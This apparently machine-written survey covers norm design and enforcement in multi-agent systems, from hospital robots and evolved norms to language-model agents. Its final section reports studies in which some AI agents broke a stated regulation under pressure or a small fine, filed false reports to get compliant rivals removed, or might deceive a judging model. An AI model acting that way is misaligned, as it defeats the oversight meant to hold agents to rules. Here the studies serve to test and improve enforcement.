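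The last possibility can undermine a sanction that looks large enough. Suppose a hospital punishes violations by taking a robot out of service for a day, and upholding its rule is worth 3 to the hospital. On a quiet day, the hospital loses only 1 by doing without the robot, so it imposes the sanction. On a busy day it would lose 4, so it doesn't punish the violation. A robot that can predict this will comply on quiet days and push into the lift on busy ones, when the hospital most needs it to wait.

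The hospital could avoid this by choosing a sanction cheap to impose, such as a fine on the supplier, or by committing itself in advance. It could also leave enforcement to someone else. Boella and van der Torre considered normative systems that delegate control to other agents, but these agents also have their own goals and may need norms and sanctions to make them do their job.

### Which norms would a lawmaker introduce?

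Boella and van der Torre also asked which obligations an agent should create if it has the power to do so. Such an agent has to predict how the others would respond to each possible norm and its sanction, then introduce the norm that best serves its own goals.

Suppose the hospital cares about the total number of deliveries through the lift. With no norm, the two robots make 2 per hour, and if they both comply they make 6, so compliance is worth 4 to the hospital. The largest sanction in its contracts is 4, and the expected sanction must be greater than 2, so the hospital has to check more than half of all lift rides.

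If the hospital would lose the equivalent of 3 deliveries per hour by checking every ride, it loses about 1.5 by checking slightly more than half, and the norm brings it a net gain of about 2.5. If it would lose 10 by checking every ride, it loses more than 5 on the necessary checks and does better without the norm. A sanction of 20 would change this, because the hospital could then check slightly more than one ride in ten and lose just over 1.

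The hospital's goal benefits both robots in this example, but a lawmaker's goals may conflict with those of the agents it regulates. If agent 1 in the key example could make the norms, it would do best to require itself to keep the key and agent 2 to hand it over. Agent 1 would reach its highest level, agent 2 would drop from 4 to 0, and general compliance would still be an equilibrium. The equilibrium test therefore doesn't protect agents from an unfair lawmaker. Requiring norms to be individually rational would exclude this norm, but somebody would have to impose that requirement on the lawmaker.

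### Forbidden states and the agents responsible

A designer usually cares about the whole system, but a sanction has to fall on particular agents. *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2008) therefore distinguishes two kinds of norm. *System norms* express the designer's view of which system behaviour is legal or desirable. *Agent-specific norms* guide an individual agent, and a programmer is supposed to build them into that agent somehow.

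In the tunnel, "the trains may not crash" is a system norm, and "train 2 may not wait" is an agent-specific one. If both trains go at once, the system enters a forbidden state, although train 2 obeyed its own norm and train 1 had none to break. Conversely, a delivery robot that exceeds its speed limit in an empty corridor breaks an agent-specific norm, but the system remains in a state that the designer considers acceptable.

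In Sergot's formal language, an agent or a group of agents brings it about that the transition from one state to the next has a certain property, such as being illegal, rather than that the resulting state has it. A group can therefore be responsible for a crash even if no member is responsible alone.

Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States*, describe the same distinction by colouring acceptable states and transitions green and unacceptable ones red. In a system with several agents, a designer can add separate colours for each agent. For instance, a state may be red for an agent with an unpaid debt but not for another agent.

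Earlier versions of this framework required every green transition from a green state to lead to another green state, so any step from a good (green) state to a bad (red) one was itself red. Kulicki and colleagues consider this rule generally desirable but make it optional. In one of their examples, a builder must finish a job by a deadline and use safe methods. The builder may work safely throughout and still miss the deadline. If the state in which the deadline has passed and the work is unfinished is red, the rule makes the step that led there red as well, even though the builder's action was safe.

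The same difficulty arises when a designer turns a system norm directly into a duty for each agent. In Hjelmblom's three-room example, such a duty would forbid every action by an agent that is too far away to help.

The distinction also affects whether sanctions work. Suppose the hospital can see that one of the two robots has pushed into the lift but not which one, so it takes s deliveries from both.

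| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0 − s, 5 − s |
| **A defects** | 5 − s, 0 − s | 1 − s, 1 − s |

When the hospital punishes both robots for the state of the system, a sanction above 2 still gives A a reason to comply if B complies. But if B defects, A is sanctioned either way and gets one more delivery by defecting. Compliance by both robots and defection by both are therefore equilibria, and a larger sanction makes the second worse for both robots without making it less stable. So no sanction can make compliance the better choice whatever the other robot does, as a sanction above 2 did when the hospital could identify the violator.

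## How is a system of norms represented, and how can a better one be found?

A hospital that draws up rules for its robots needs to know what the rules imply and whether different rules would work better. Both questions are hard because a normative system includes everything that follows from the written rules, and few people could list it all. Odelstad and Boman use algebra to describe the whole system by a small part of it. They also suggest that a multi-agent system could try different versions of this part and keep the best.

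### Conditions ordered by implication

The algebra starts from two collections of conditions. One contains the possible grounds, which describe facts. The other contains the possible consequences, which state what an agent must, may or may not do. A small example needs only four conditions:

| Symbol | Condition | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| m | The ward has a measles patient. | grounds |
| i | The ward is under isolation. | grounds |
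| e | The robot may not enter the ward. | consequences |
| b | The robot may not deliver to a bed in the ward. | consequences |

By the hospital's definitions, every ward with a measles patient is under isolation, so m implies i. A robot must enter the ward to reach a bed, so e implies b. A condition that implies another is stronger than it, so m is stronger than i, and e is stronger than b.

A designer can also combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", which makes each collection a Boolean algebra. A *Boolean quasi-ordering* is a Boolean algebra together with a relation R, where aRb means that a implies b. The relation must meet these requirements:

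- Every condition implies itself.
- If a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c.
- If a implies b and a implies c, then a implies "b and c".
- If a implies b, then not-b implies not-a.
- "a and b" implies a.
- A condition that always holds does not imply one that never holds.

Without the last requirement, every condition could imply every other.

R contains all the implications of pure logic and can also contain others, such as the implication that a ward with a measles patient is under isolation, which depends on the hospital's definitions. R is only a "quasi-ordering" because two different conditions can imply each other. If the hospital hangs a red sign on the door of every ward under isolation and on no other door, then "the door has a red sign" and "the ward is under isolation" imply each other, even though they mean different things. Odelstad and Boman keep such conditions separate,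 which is useful if the hospital later changes its signs.

### Norms as links

A norm is a link from a ground to a consequence. The rule that robots may not enter wards under isolation is the pair ⟨i, e⟩. Three more norms follow from it:

- ⟨m, e⟩: If the ward has a measles patient, the robot may not enter.
- ⟨i, b⟩: If the ward is under isolation, the robot may not deliver to a bed there.
- ⟨m, b⟩: If the ward has a measles patient, the robot may not deliver to a bed there.

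A norm therefore carries over to any stronger ground and any weaker consequence, but the reverse does not hold. If the hospital had written only ⟨m, e⟩, robots could still enter a ward isolated for another reason.

In his 2009 essay, Odelstad describes this with the idea of a narrow norm. The four conditions form a chain from m to i to e to b. The norm ⟨i, e⟩ joins the middle two and ⟨m, b⟩ joins the ends, so ⟨i, e⟩ is narrower. In general, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ is at least as narrow as ⟨b₁, b₂⟩ exactly when b₁ implies a₁ and a₂ implies b₂.

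A *joining-system* consists of two orderings and a set J of links from one to the other. J must meet three conditions:

1. If J contains a norm, it also contains every norm that is less narrow.
2. If several grounds each lead to the same consequence, then so does their least upper bound, if they have one. For two grounds, this is "one or the other".
3. If one ground leads to several consequences, then it also leads to their greatest lower bound, if they have one. For two consequences, this is "both".

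Odelstad and Boman represent a normative system as a joining-system between two Boolean quasi-orderings, one of grounds and one of consequences. In such a system, if measles and norovirus are each a ground for closing a ward to robots, then "measles or norovirus" is also a ground for closing it.

### When a few norms determine the rest

A norm is *minimal* if the system contains no strictly narrower norm. In the example, only ⟨i, e⟩ is minimal. Anyone who knows ⟨i, e⟩ and the two orderings can work out the other three norms.

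This works for a whole system if it satisfies *connectivity*: for every norm, there is a minimal norm at least as narrow. The minimal norms then determine all the others. Connectivity holds whenever both orderings are complete, which means every set of conditions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. A Boolean algebra with finitely many conditions is always complete, so connectivity holds for any robot with a finite vocabulary.

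With infinitely many conditions, connectivity can fail. Suppose a robot's vocabulary includes "a person is at most x metres away" for every fraction x, and the robot must stop whenever this holds for some x below √2. For any fraction below √2, there is a larger one still below √2, so every norm of this form has a narrower one, and none is minimal.

*Normative systems and their revision* (2003) similarly claims that certain "connecting norms" determine the whole of a legal system if the system is logically well-formed. The main example is a set of rules under which someone acquires movable property and another person's earlier rights to it end.

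Odelstad points out that any change to a well-formed system must change at least one of its narrowest norms. Suppose the hospital wants to let robots into measles wards. Deleting ⟨m, e⟩ has no effect, because it still follows from ⟨i, e⟩. The hospital has to change the isolation rule or stop counting measles wards as under isolation.

Odelstad and Boman left open whether minimal norms are also enough to decide which actions are forbidden. The difficulty is that their elimination procedure uses elementary norms, whose consequence is a single normative position, while minimal norms often have compound consequences. Suppose the hospital has two rules with the same ground:

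- If the ward is under isolation, the robot shall see to it that it is not in the ward.
- If the ward is under isolation, the robot shall see to it that the nurses' desk has a report.

By the third condition, the system also contains a norm that requires both. This norm is narrower than either rule, so neither rule is minimal. A program that checked only norms that are both minimal and elementary would find none here and would wrongly let the robot enter the ward. Splitting the compound norm into its parts avoids the mistake here, but compound norms with "or" are harder to handle. Odelstad and Boman explain that the elimination rules ignore the order of the consequences, although this order helps determine which norms are minimal.

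### Concepts between facts and duties

The concept "under isolation" also reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose ten different facts can put a ward under isolation, and isolation has eight consequences for robots, visitors and staff. The hospital would need 80 rules to link each fact directly to each consequence, but with the concept it needs only 10 rules about when a ward is under isolation and 8 about what follows.

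The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described ownership in this way in the 1950s. Purchase or inheritance can make someone an owner, and legal consequences follow from being one. On Ross's view, the word "ownership" merely stands for the connection between these facts and consequences. Odelstad calls such a concept an *intermediary*. If the hospital decides that a new infection also requires isolation, it can add one rule and all eight consequences will follow.

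Some intermediaries have no complete list of grounds. Odelstad's example is "work of equal value" in the Swedish Equal Opportunities Act. Two jobs clearly have equal value if they require the same knowledge, skills, responsibility and effort under the same working conditions. But one job may require more knowledge and the other more responsibility, and the Act has no rule for when these differences balance out. A person can judge such a case, but a program cannot if it only derives consequences from grounds.

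### Trying out sets of norms

The effects of a normative system are hard to predict, even when its logic is clear. Two sensible rules can together trap a robot between its neighbours, and a rule worded identically for all agents may end up restricting only one of them. Odelstad and Boman therefore suggest an experimental approach. The designer provides a vocabulary of grounds and consequences, and a way to score each run. The multi-agent system then runs with every possible set of minimal norms and keeps the set that scores best. The designer can also change the vocabulary, which Odelstad and Boman compare to a mutation because it can greatly change how well the system works.

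Odelstad (2007), in *Agents, Norms and Forest Cleaning*, applied this proposal to the robot that decides which trees to remove from a young forest. His model divides the stand into numbered areas, and each state records which areas the robot has cleared, which remain, and which comes next. One possible norm applies when a damaged tree is less than half a metre from an undamaged tree of a desirable diameter, and all other undamaged trees are more than half a metre from that undamaged tree. In that case, the robot may not save the damaged tree.

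Nobody can judge the robot's work until it has finished the whole stand, and field trials are slow and expensive. Odelstad and his colleagues therefore used a simulator, which can create many different stands of the same type from measurements of one forest, such as a ten-year-old spruce forest in central Sweden. They intended to test each set of norms on several of these stands.

Even with a simulator, it may be unclear which set of norms is better. A procedure that gives a better result than another on every stand is better overall. If each does better on some stands, Odelstad says that ranking them is difficult and often impossible. The score for a single stand also has to combine several attributes, such as the number of trees per hectare and the average distance between them. Odelstad suggests that a designer who cannot find the best procedure might settle for an acceptable one. The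 paper is a preliminary report, so it describes the search but does not carry it out.

Hjelmblom and Odelstad's Prolog program makes such experiments possible, and a separate Java program displays the agents. If the norms forbid every action an agent could take, the run fails. Hjelmblom and Odelstad considered letting the agent do nothing in that case, as though it were "confused", but doing nothing would then always be allowed, even if a norm prohibited it. They also suggested turning the software into a game where the player is the legislator, or asking people to work out a system's norms by watching its agents.

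### Evolving norms for three explorers

Hjelmblom carried out such a search in *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* (2015). Three robots start on the same corner square of a grid and try to visit as many squares as possible in a fixed number of moves. Each robot can see which neighbouring squares have been visited and the positions of other robots within two squares. It prefers unvisited squares to visited ones and any move to standing still, and it breaks ties at random.

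The norms depend on how many squares two robots' protected zones share, as they did for the waste robots. For each current overlap, Hjelmblom included one norm about each possible next overlap, which makes 24 norms. Each norm can take one of nine forms, from forbidding nothing to forbidding two of the four ways a condition can change or stay the same. This gives 9²⁴ possible systems, or about 8 × 10²².

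Testing them all was out of the question, so Hjelmblom used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Start with 100 candidate systems. Half are random, and half forbid nothing.
2. Run each candidate on three grids of different shapes (6 × 8, 7 × 7 and 10 × 5), with one move for every square not yet visited at the start. The score is the average share of these squares that the robots visit. If a robot ever has no permitted action, the score is zero.
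3. Choose parents at random, with a better chance for candidates with higher scores.
4. Combine and randomly alter the parents to produce new candidates. The best quarter of the old ones may also survive.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 100 generations.

The roughly 10,000 tests took five to six hours on a laptop, or about two seconds each. At that speed, testing every system would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ years.

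The best score in the first generation was about 0.78, from a system that forbade nothing. The best score overall was just above 0.86, and scores did not clearly improve after about 25 generations. Hjelmblom reports a gain of roughly three more squares per run, although 0.08 of the grid's 48 unvisited squares is closer to four.

One of the two best systems had eight norms that were supposed to forbid something, but by Hjelmblom's definitions, four of them never can. For example, one applies when two zones do not overlap, and forbids keeping an overlap of two squares. The other four forbid these changes in overlap:

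| Overlap before the move | Forbidden overlap after it | What the norm prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | stepping onto another robot's square |
| 4 | 4 | standing still when diagonally next to another robot |
| 2 | 4 | moving closer until the robots touch at a corner |
| 0 | 1 | letting the zones begin to overlap at a corner |

The ban on standing still makes little difference, because standing still is already every robot's last choice.

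Fourteen of the best candidates scored above 0.85. Thirteen of them forbade stepping onto another robot's square, and eleven forbade going from an overlap of two to an overlap of four. Hjelmblom kept only these two rules. In test runs, robots that followed them visited two to three more squares on average than robots without norms.

The average is better evidence than the top scores. The robots break ties at random, so the same system can score differently each time, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. The 0.78 is also partly luck, since it was the best result from about fifty identical systems. Hjelmblom does not report how many test runs the average is based on.

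The rule about overlaps of two and four would have been useful for the waste robots. Their hand-written norms let a robot approach another by way of a corner, through overlaps of one, two, four and six. The evolved rule blocks this route at the third step. Hjelmblom's search found the rule without anyone having to notice the gap in the hand-written norms, although it was designed to spread robots out, not to keep them safe.

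The score measures only exploration. There is no penalty for sharing a square, and the robots start on a shared square. The search produced a ban on stepping onto another robot's square because such moves waste time. If collisions had helped the robots explore, the search would have favoured norms that permitted them. A designer who cares about collisions must therefore include them in the score or forbid them from the start.

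Giving a score of zero to systems that leave a robot without a permitted action is also only a partial safeguard, because a system can pass three test runs and still leave a robot without one in a position that those runs never reached. A designer would need to check the reachable positions separately, as in the search for states where compliance can continue.

Hjelmblom admits that it would not be very difficult to plan a route that covers the whole 7 × 7 grid in 48 moves. Such a plan would score 1, well above the evolved norms. But the designer would need a new plan whenever the grid changed, whereas the norms would still apply. The experiment only partly supports this advantage, because it used the same three grids to select the norms and to score them. Hjelmblom leaves a comparison with hand-designed systems for future work.

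*Norm-Regulation of Agent Systems*, a thesis on the same architecture, presents evolution as a way to turn these programs into problem-solving tools. In both works, the search happens before the agents start their real task. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), the agents do the search themselves, using a genetic algorithm to produce norms. When an agent breaks a norm, they consider that agent's explanation before deciding on a sanction or looking for an alternative norm.

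### Laws that leave every goal within reach

Shoham and Tennenholtz had judged rules by a guarantee instead of a score. An agent's state is "focal" if the agent may need to start from it or reach it. A social law is *useful* if every agent can get from any of its focal states to any other by a plan that obeys the law, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Suppose two robots use a circular corridor with four stations, and every station is focal. At each step, both robots act at the same time, and each can go clockwise, go anticlockwise or stay. They start at different stations and must not collide.

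| Law | Is it useful? |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | No, because the other robot may block the way or come from the opposite direction. |
| Both robots must stay. | No, because neither robot can reach another station. |
| Each robot may go clockwise or stay. | No, because the robot in front may stay forever. |
| Both robots must always go clockwise. | Yes, because the robots stay the same distance apart, and each reaches any other station within three steps. |

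The only useful law in the table allows each robot only one action at each step. If the designer also allowed the robots to stay in place, neither could be sure of reaching its destination. A more permissive law can therefore be worse for every agent it regulates.

A good law is easy to find in such a small example, but the number of candidates grows quickly. If a law must allow at least one of the three actions at each station, each station has seven possible sets of allowed actions. Four stations give 2,401 possible laws, and forty give about 6 × 10³³. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, as is the search for norms that make every agent better off.

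They also identified conditions under which the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Restrictions can help by reducing the number of candidate laws. If the designer has already settled most of the law and has only ten actions left to permit or forbid, there are 1,024 candidates, however large the building is, and a program can check them one by one.

In *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (2007), van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge replaced focal states with a formula of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents is able to ensure. The designer of the corridor could require that the robots never collide and that robot 1 can always ensure that it reaches station 3. A law is effective if the formula is true once the forbidden actions are removed. Designers can therefore state many more kinds of goal, and existing model-checking programs can test whether a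 law achieves them. Deciding whether an effective law exists is still NP-complete, despite the richer language.

A guarantee of this kind covers every possible course of events, including those a test run might miss. However, it only shows whether a law works, not how well. If two laws guarantee that a robot reaches its station, but the robot needs three steps under one and thirty under the other, a designer who wants the faster law has to add a time limit to the goal or compare the laws by a score.

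### Choosing norms from a list

Often the designer already has a list of proposed norms and needs to decide which to adopt. In *Automating Decision Making to Help Establish Norm-Based Regulations* (2017), Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues showed how to write these decisions as linear programs, which standard software can solve. They considered norms that exclude each other, can replace each other, or are more general versions of others. They also considered different reasons to prefer a set of norms, including its cost and the moral values it supports.

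A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. For norms, each variable is 1 if the designer adopts the norm and 0 if not. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has four proposed norms and a budget of 5.

| Norm | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: Robots keep right in every corridor. | 6 | 4 |
| B: Robots keep right in the main corridor. | 4 | 1 |
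| C: Robots leave the lift when a stretcher arrives. | 5 | 2 |
| D: Robots use only the service lift. | 6 | 3 |

A already includes B, so there is no reason to adopt both. C and D are two solutions to the same problem, so the hospital needs only one of them. The program is therefore:

maximise 6A + 4B + 5C + 6D

subject to A + B ≤ 1, C + D ≤ 1 and 4A + B + 2C + 3D ≤ 5

The best choice is B and D, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4. A simpler method is to adopt norms in order of benefit per unit of cost, highest first. This gives B, then C, for a benefit of only 9, with too little budget left for another norm. With a budget of 7, the best choice would be A and D, with a benefit of 12.

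Problems with yes-or-no variables can also be very hard in the worst case, but modern software solves many large ones. Estimating each norm's benefit is the greater difficulty. The sum assumes that these benefits are known and that they do not depend on which other norms are in force, except where the designer has added a restriction. In the circular corridor, a rule that robot 1 must go clockwise is useless unless robot 2 has the same rule, and adding up the benefits of the two rules would miss this. Hjelmblom's method captures such effects because it simulates each set of norms as a whole, but it needs a simulation for every candidate set. A designer could use a linear program to draw up a shortlist, then simulate the sets on it.

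Hjelmblom's search, the useful social laws and the linear program above all assume that agents obey the norms. If agents can break them, the designer also has to consider whether they would prefer to, because a set of norms with an excellent score may be one that no agent follows. A search can account for this by simulating agents that drop a norm when breaking it benefits them more than following it.

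### Who decides what counts as better?

A search can only find norms that are good by the measure it uses, so whoever sets the measure has a large influence on the norms. In the forest, the owner would normally set it. Odelstad defines each cleaning task by its purpose as well as by the type of forest, and two owners with different plans for the same stand could need different norms. In a hospital with robots from competing suppliers, the choice of measure is more contentious.

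Odelstad and Boman say that the measure could have several dimensions and include fairness. They think that this might allow a designer to treat agents as cooperative even if they have no common interest beyond avoiding destructive conflicts. But efficiency and fairness can favour different norms. Suppose a search compares three normative systems for three waste robots, with these invented results:

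| System | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| Y | 22 | 22 | 21 | 65 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

X has the highest total, and Y is best for the robot that collects least. Z is the most equal, but every robot collects more under Y, so choosing by equality alone would leave all three robots worse off.

A designer could combine the two aims by adding w times the smallest amount to the total. X then scores 75 + 5w and Y scores 65 + 21w, so Y scores higher if w is greater than 0.625. This settles the choice between X and Y only if everyone accepts the value of w, and robot 1's owner will want a lower value than robot 3's owner will.

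The search could instead report every system that no other system beats for all the robots. It would discard Z and leave people to choose between X and Y. This avoids hiding a disputed judgement in a number, but with many agents and several attributes, the list could become too long to be useful.

The conflict may also disappear if the agents can share what they collect. If one company owns all three robots, it has no reason to care which one picks up the waste, so X is better. If the robots have different owners, they could adopt X and divide the 75 units equally. Each would receive 25, which is more than any robot gets under Y. But robot 1 would have to hand over 15 units and robot 2 would have to hand over 5, so the owners would need another norm requiring these transfers.

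## Do language-model agents keep to norms they are given?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when another program acts on what it writes, for example by publishing an advertisement it wrote or cancelling a reservation it named. The easiest way to give such an agent a norm is to put a sentence in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. Nobody has to choose a vocabulary of grounds and consequences or translate the sentence into one of the seven normative positions first.

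### Compliance without a permitted set

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulate agents that fish in a shared lake. Each agent may take up to 100 fish per round, after which the stock partly recovers. One norm in the prompt is to fish in ways that keep the stock healthy for the long term. By the simulation's formula, the stock can grow by at most 225 fish per round, so 20 agents who share equally can take about 11 each indefinitely. In a DALMAS, the designer would have to calculate this limit and write it as a quota, but here the designer writes only the general norm.

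That sentence is added to the prompt along with the agent's goal and the latest information about the lake, and the model produces an action. No program derives a set of permitted actions from the sentence, so a catch of 100 fish always remains available. Compliance is judged after the agent acts. Ye and Steinhardt define a function V that takes the agent's transcript, the record of what it wrote and did, and returns 1 if the transcript violates the norms and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, V is another language model that receives the norms and the agent's last three rounds, and it can also return 0.5 to indicate uncertainty.

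This definition covers far more norms. Another of their simulations has a norm against deceptive advertising, which nobody knows how to write as a condition on the squares of a grid. The feasible actions in that simulation are all posts of up to 200 words, which are too many for a program to check one by one. A transcript also shows how the agent reached its result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, point out that an agent can finish a task while skipping a required consent check, and that nobody would notice this by looking at the finished work.

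A norm that a judge must interpret is less precise than a set of permitted actions, and it doesn't guarantee compliance. Whether a catch of 15 fish is compatible with a healthy stock has no definite answer until a judge gives one, and another judge may disagree. The judge also rules only after the fish are caught, too late to prevent the violation as a permitted set would.

Zhao and colleagues use a language model to convert laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, into rules that a program can check. The program then audits the complete record of each run. It can determine definitively whether the run complied with any rule that fits the format, although the rule itself is a model's translation of the law. They tested agents under pressure, such as urgent requests from a simulated chief executive, and report a widespread trade-off between finishing the task and complying.

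### Recognising a violation

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested whether five models that accept both text and images can recognise norms in stories. The stories covered five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories. In some, a character complied, with or without praise. In others, a character broke the norm and got no response, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last kind, a bystander also punished the people who had let the offender off.

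Each model read the 30 stories and then saw them as four-panel comic strips. It answered eight questions each time, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had scolded the offender.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

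The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Intern-VL3. GPT-4o made 3 mistakes in 240 answers on the text and 18 in 240 on the images.

The models did worst on the stories about punishing people who fail to punish. A rule that requires this punishment is a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to violations of other norms. Median accuracy was 75% on these stories, compared with 95.8% on ordinary violations and 90.6% on compliance. The overall scores partly hide this weakness because one of the questions asks whether anyone punishes the non-punishers, and the right answer is "no" in 25 of the 30 stories. A model could therefore score 83% on that question by always answering "no".

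The test was also fairly easy. The norms are familiar, and GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew most of the comics. Two of the researchers set the correct answers, with outside checks on two of the five norms. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to which questions are hard than to what current models can do.

Models have much more trouble when a norm is unfamiliar and nobody states it. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins two agents discussing difficult exam questions. The two reply "No response." unless the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates rarely worked out the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a separate module to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped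 considerably, but the newcomer then also copied the others' meaningless habits, and it copied them more as it got better at following the real norm. An agent that is told the norm in its prompt doesn't have to infer it, but still has to follow it.

### When compliance costs money

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, told to keep costs low. The assistant had to choose one of five vendors. The cheapest charged $2,800. Only two had an environmental certificate, and the cheaper of these charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. In the strictest version of the prompt, a state regulation "requires" certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. A DALMAS agent would discard the three uncertified vendors and pay $5,200 every time.

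Averaged across all versions of the prompt, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages are hard to interpret because one version includes a statement that certification is not mandatory, and another mentions only that a regulation exists. An agent that picks an uncertified vendor after reading that certification is not mandatory has broken no norm, but its choice still counts as non-compliance in the averages.

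The version with "requires" gives clearer evidence. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. (Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences between models mean little.)

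The small fine equals the $2,400 that a violation saves, so breaking the rule pays unless an audit is certain. With a fine of $7,200 and a "likely" audit, compliance is cheaper if the chance of an audit exceeds one in three, and Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance. The small fine made some agents less compliant than they had been with no sanction. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for rather than something forbidden.

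Pressure from the user had an even larger effect. With the neutral wording and a small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or lower when an employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asks brought Qwen 3.5 back to 100%, but no other model exceeded 45%. Mentioning that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. These tests used the wording that only mentions a regulation, so they partly measure whether a model treats a mentioned regulation as binding.

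In 96% of 6,743 cases, the agent mentioned the regulation while recommending an uncertified vendor, so the violations were at least visible. Many agents also corrected themselves when the employee only asked them to double-check.

Each of these agents acted alone and only heard about others. Agents in a group may also help decide how strictly norms are enforced. *PAVE* describes an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents built on models tuned for reasoning chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

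### Agents that report one another

Ye and Steinhardt studied what happens when agents compete and can report each other's violations. Besides the lake, they built two other environments.

| Environment | What an agent does | Its reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | writes posts to promote a product | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | answers the same request as a rival | 1 if it wins a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
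| Fishing | decides how many fish to take | the fish it catches | a United Nations code for responsible fisheries |

Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two environments and 4 to 20 on the lake. All agents had the norms in their prompts, but half were "bad" agents, which Ye and Steinhardt produced in two ways. Some ran on a model with extra training on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. Others had an additional prompt that urged them to win at any cost and, in its stronger versions, encouraged them to misuse the reporting system. The "good" agents had matching training on sound advice and secure code, or a friendly prompt.

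The badly trained agents broke the norms far more often than their counterparts, although they were prompted to comply. In the simplest reporting system, a single report removed the accused agent from the competition. The badly trained agents used this system to file false reports against rivals, although they had not been trained to do so. On social media and among the chatbots, the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as those that had broken norms.

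On the lake, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fisher gains most when those who overfish are removed. Agents with the aggressive prompt were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds.

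Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make reporting harder to misuse:

- **Checked:** A small, cheap language model examines each report, and the accused is removed only if the model confirms a violation.
- **Backfire:** As in Checked, but the system also removes a reporter whose accusation fails the check.
- **RepVote:** Each agent has a reliability score based on its past reports. The scores of everyone who reports the same agent add up, and a check takes place only when the sum reaches 2/3.
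- **EscRepVote:** As in RepVote, but false reports lower the score by more than valid ones raise it, and each further false report costs more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has the score

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Every agent therefore starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity. With k = 3, an agent that has filed only false reports has these scores:

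| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The difference matters most for an agent that mixes honest and false reports. After ten of each, its score would be 0.52 under RepVote but 0.07 under EscRepVote.

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one had removed as a run went on. They condensed this into a number that is 1 for a system that removes agents at random and higher for one that mainly removes violators. The results for the badly trained agents were:

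| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In the comparison that Ye and Steinhardt highlight, their best system removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest one while removing the same share of violators. But no system was best everywhere. Backfire did worse than chance among the badly trained chatbots, because it also punishes honest mistakes and the checker's errors. But against chatbots explicitly told to misuse reporting, it scored 6.83 and EscRepVote only 1.83. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

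Real populations will not divide so neatly into good and bad agents. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might try to deceive the checker, a case their experiments did not cover.

### How reliable is the judge?

All these results depend on V's classifications of which agents had broken a norm. V was a fairly cheap model, GPT-5-mini, so Ye and Steinhardt compared its classifications with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which used more detailed criteria.

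| Environment | Agents | The two judges agreed on | Violators, by the stronger judge | Of these, missed by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 896 | 88.8% | 341 | 83 |
| Chatbots | 887 | 80.8% | 548 | 110 |
| Fishing | 480 | 81.5% | 335 | 81 |

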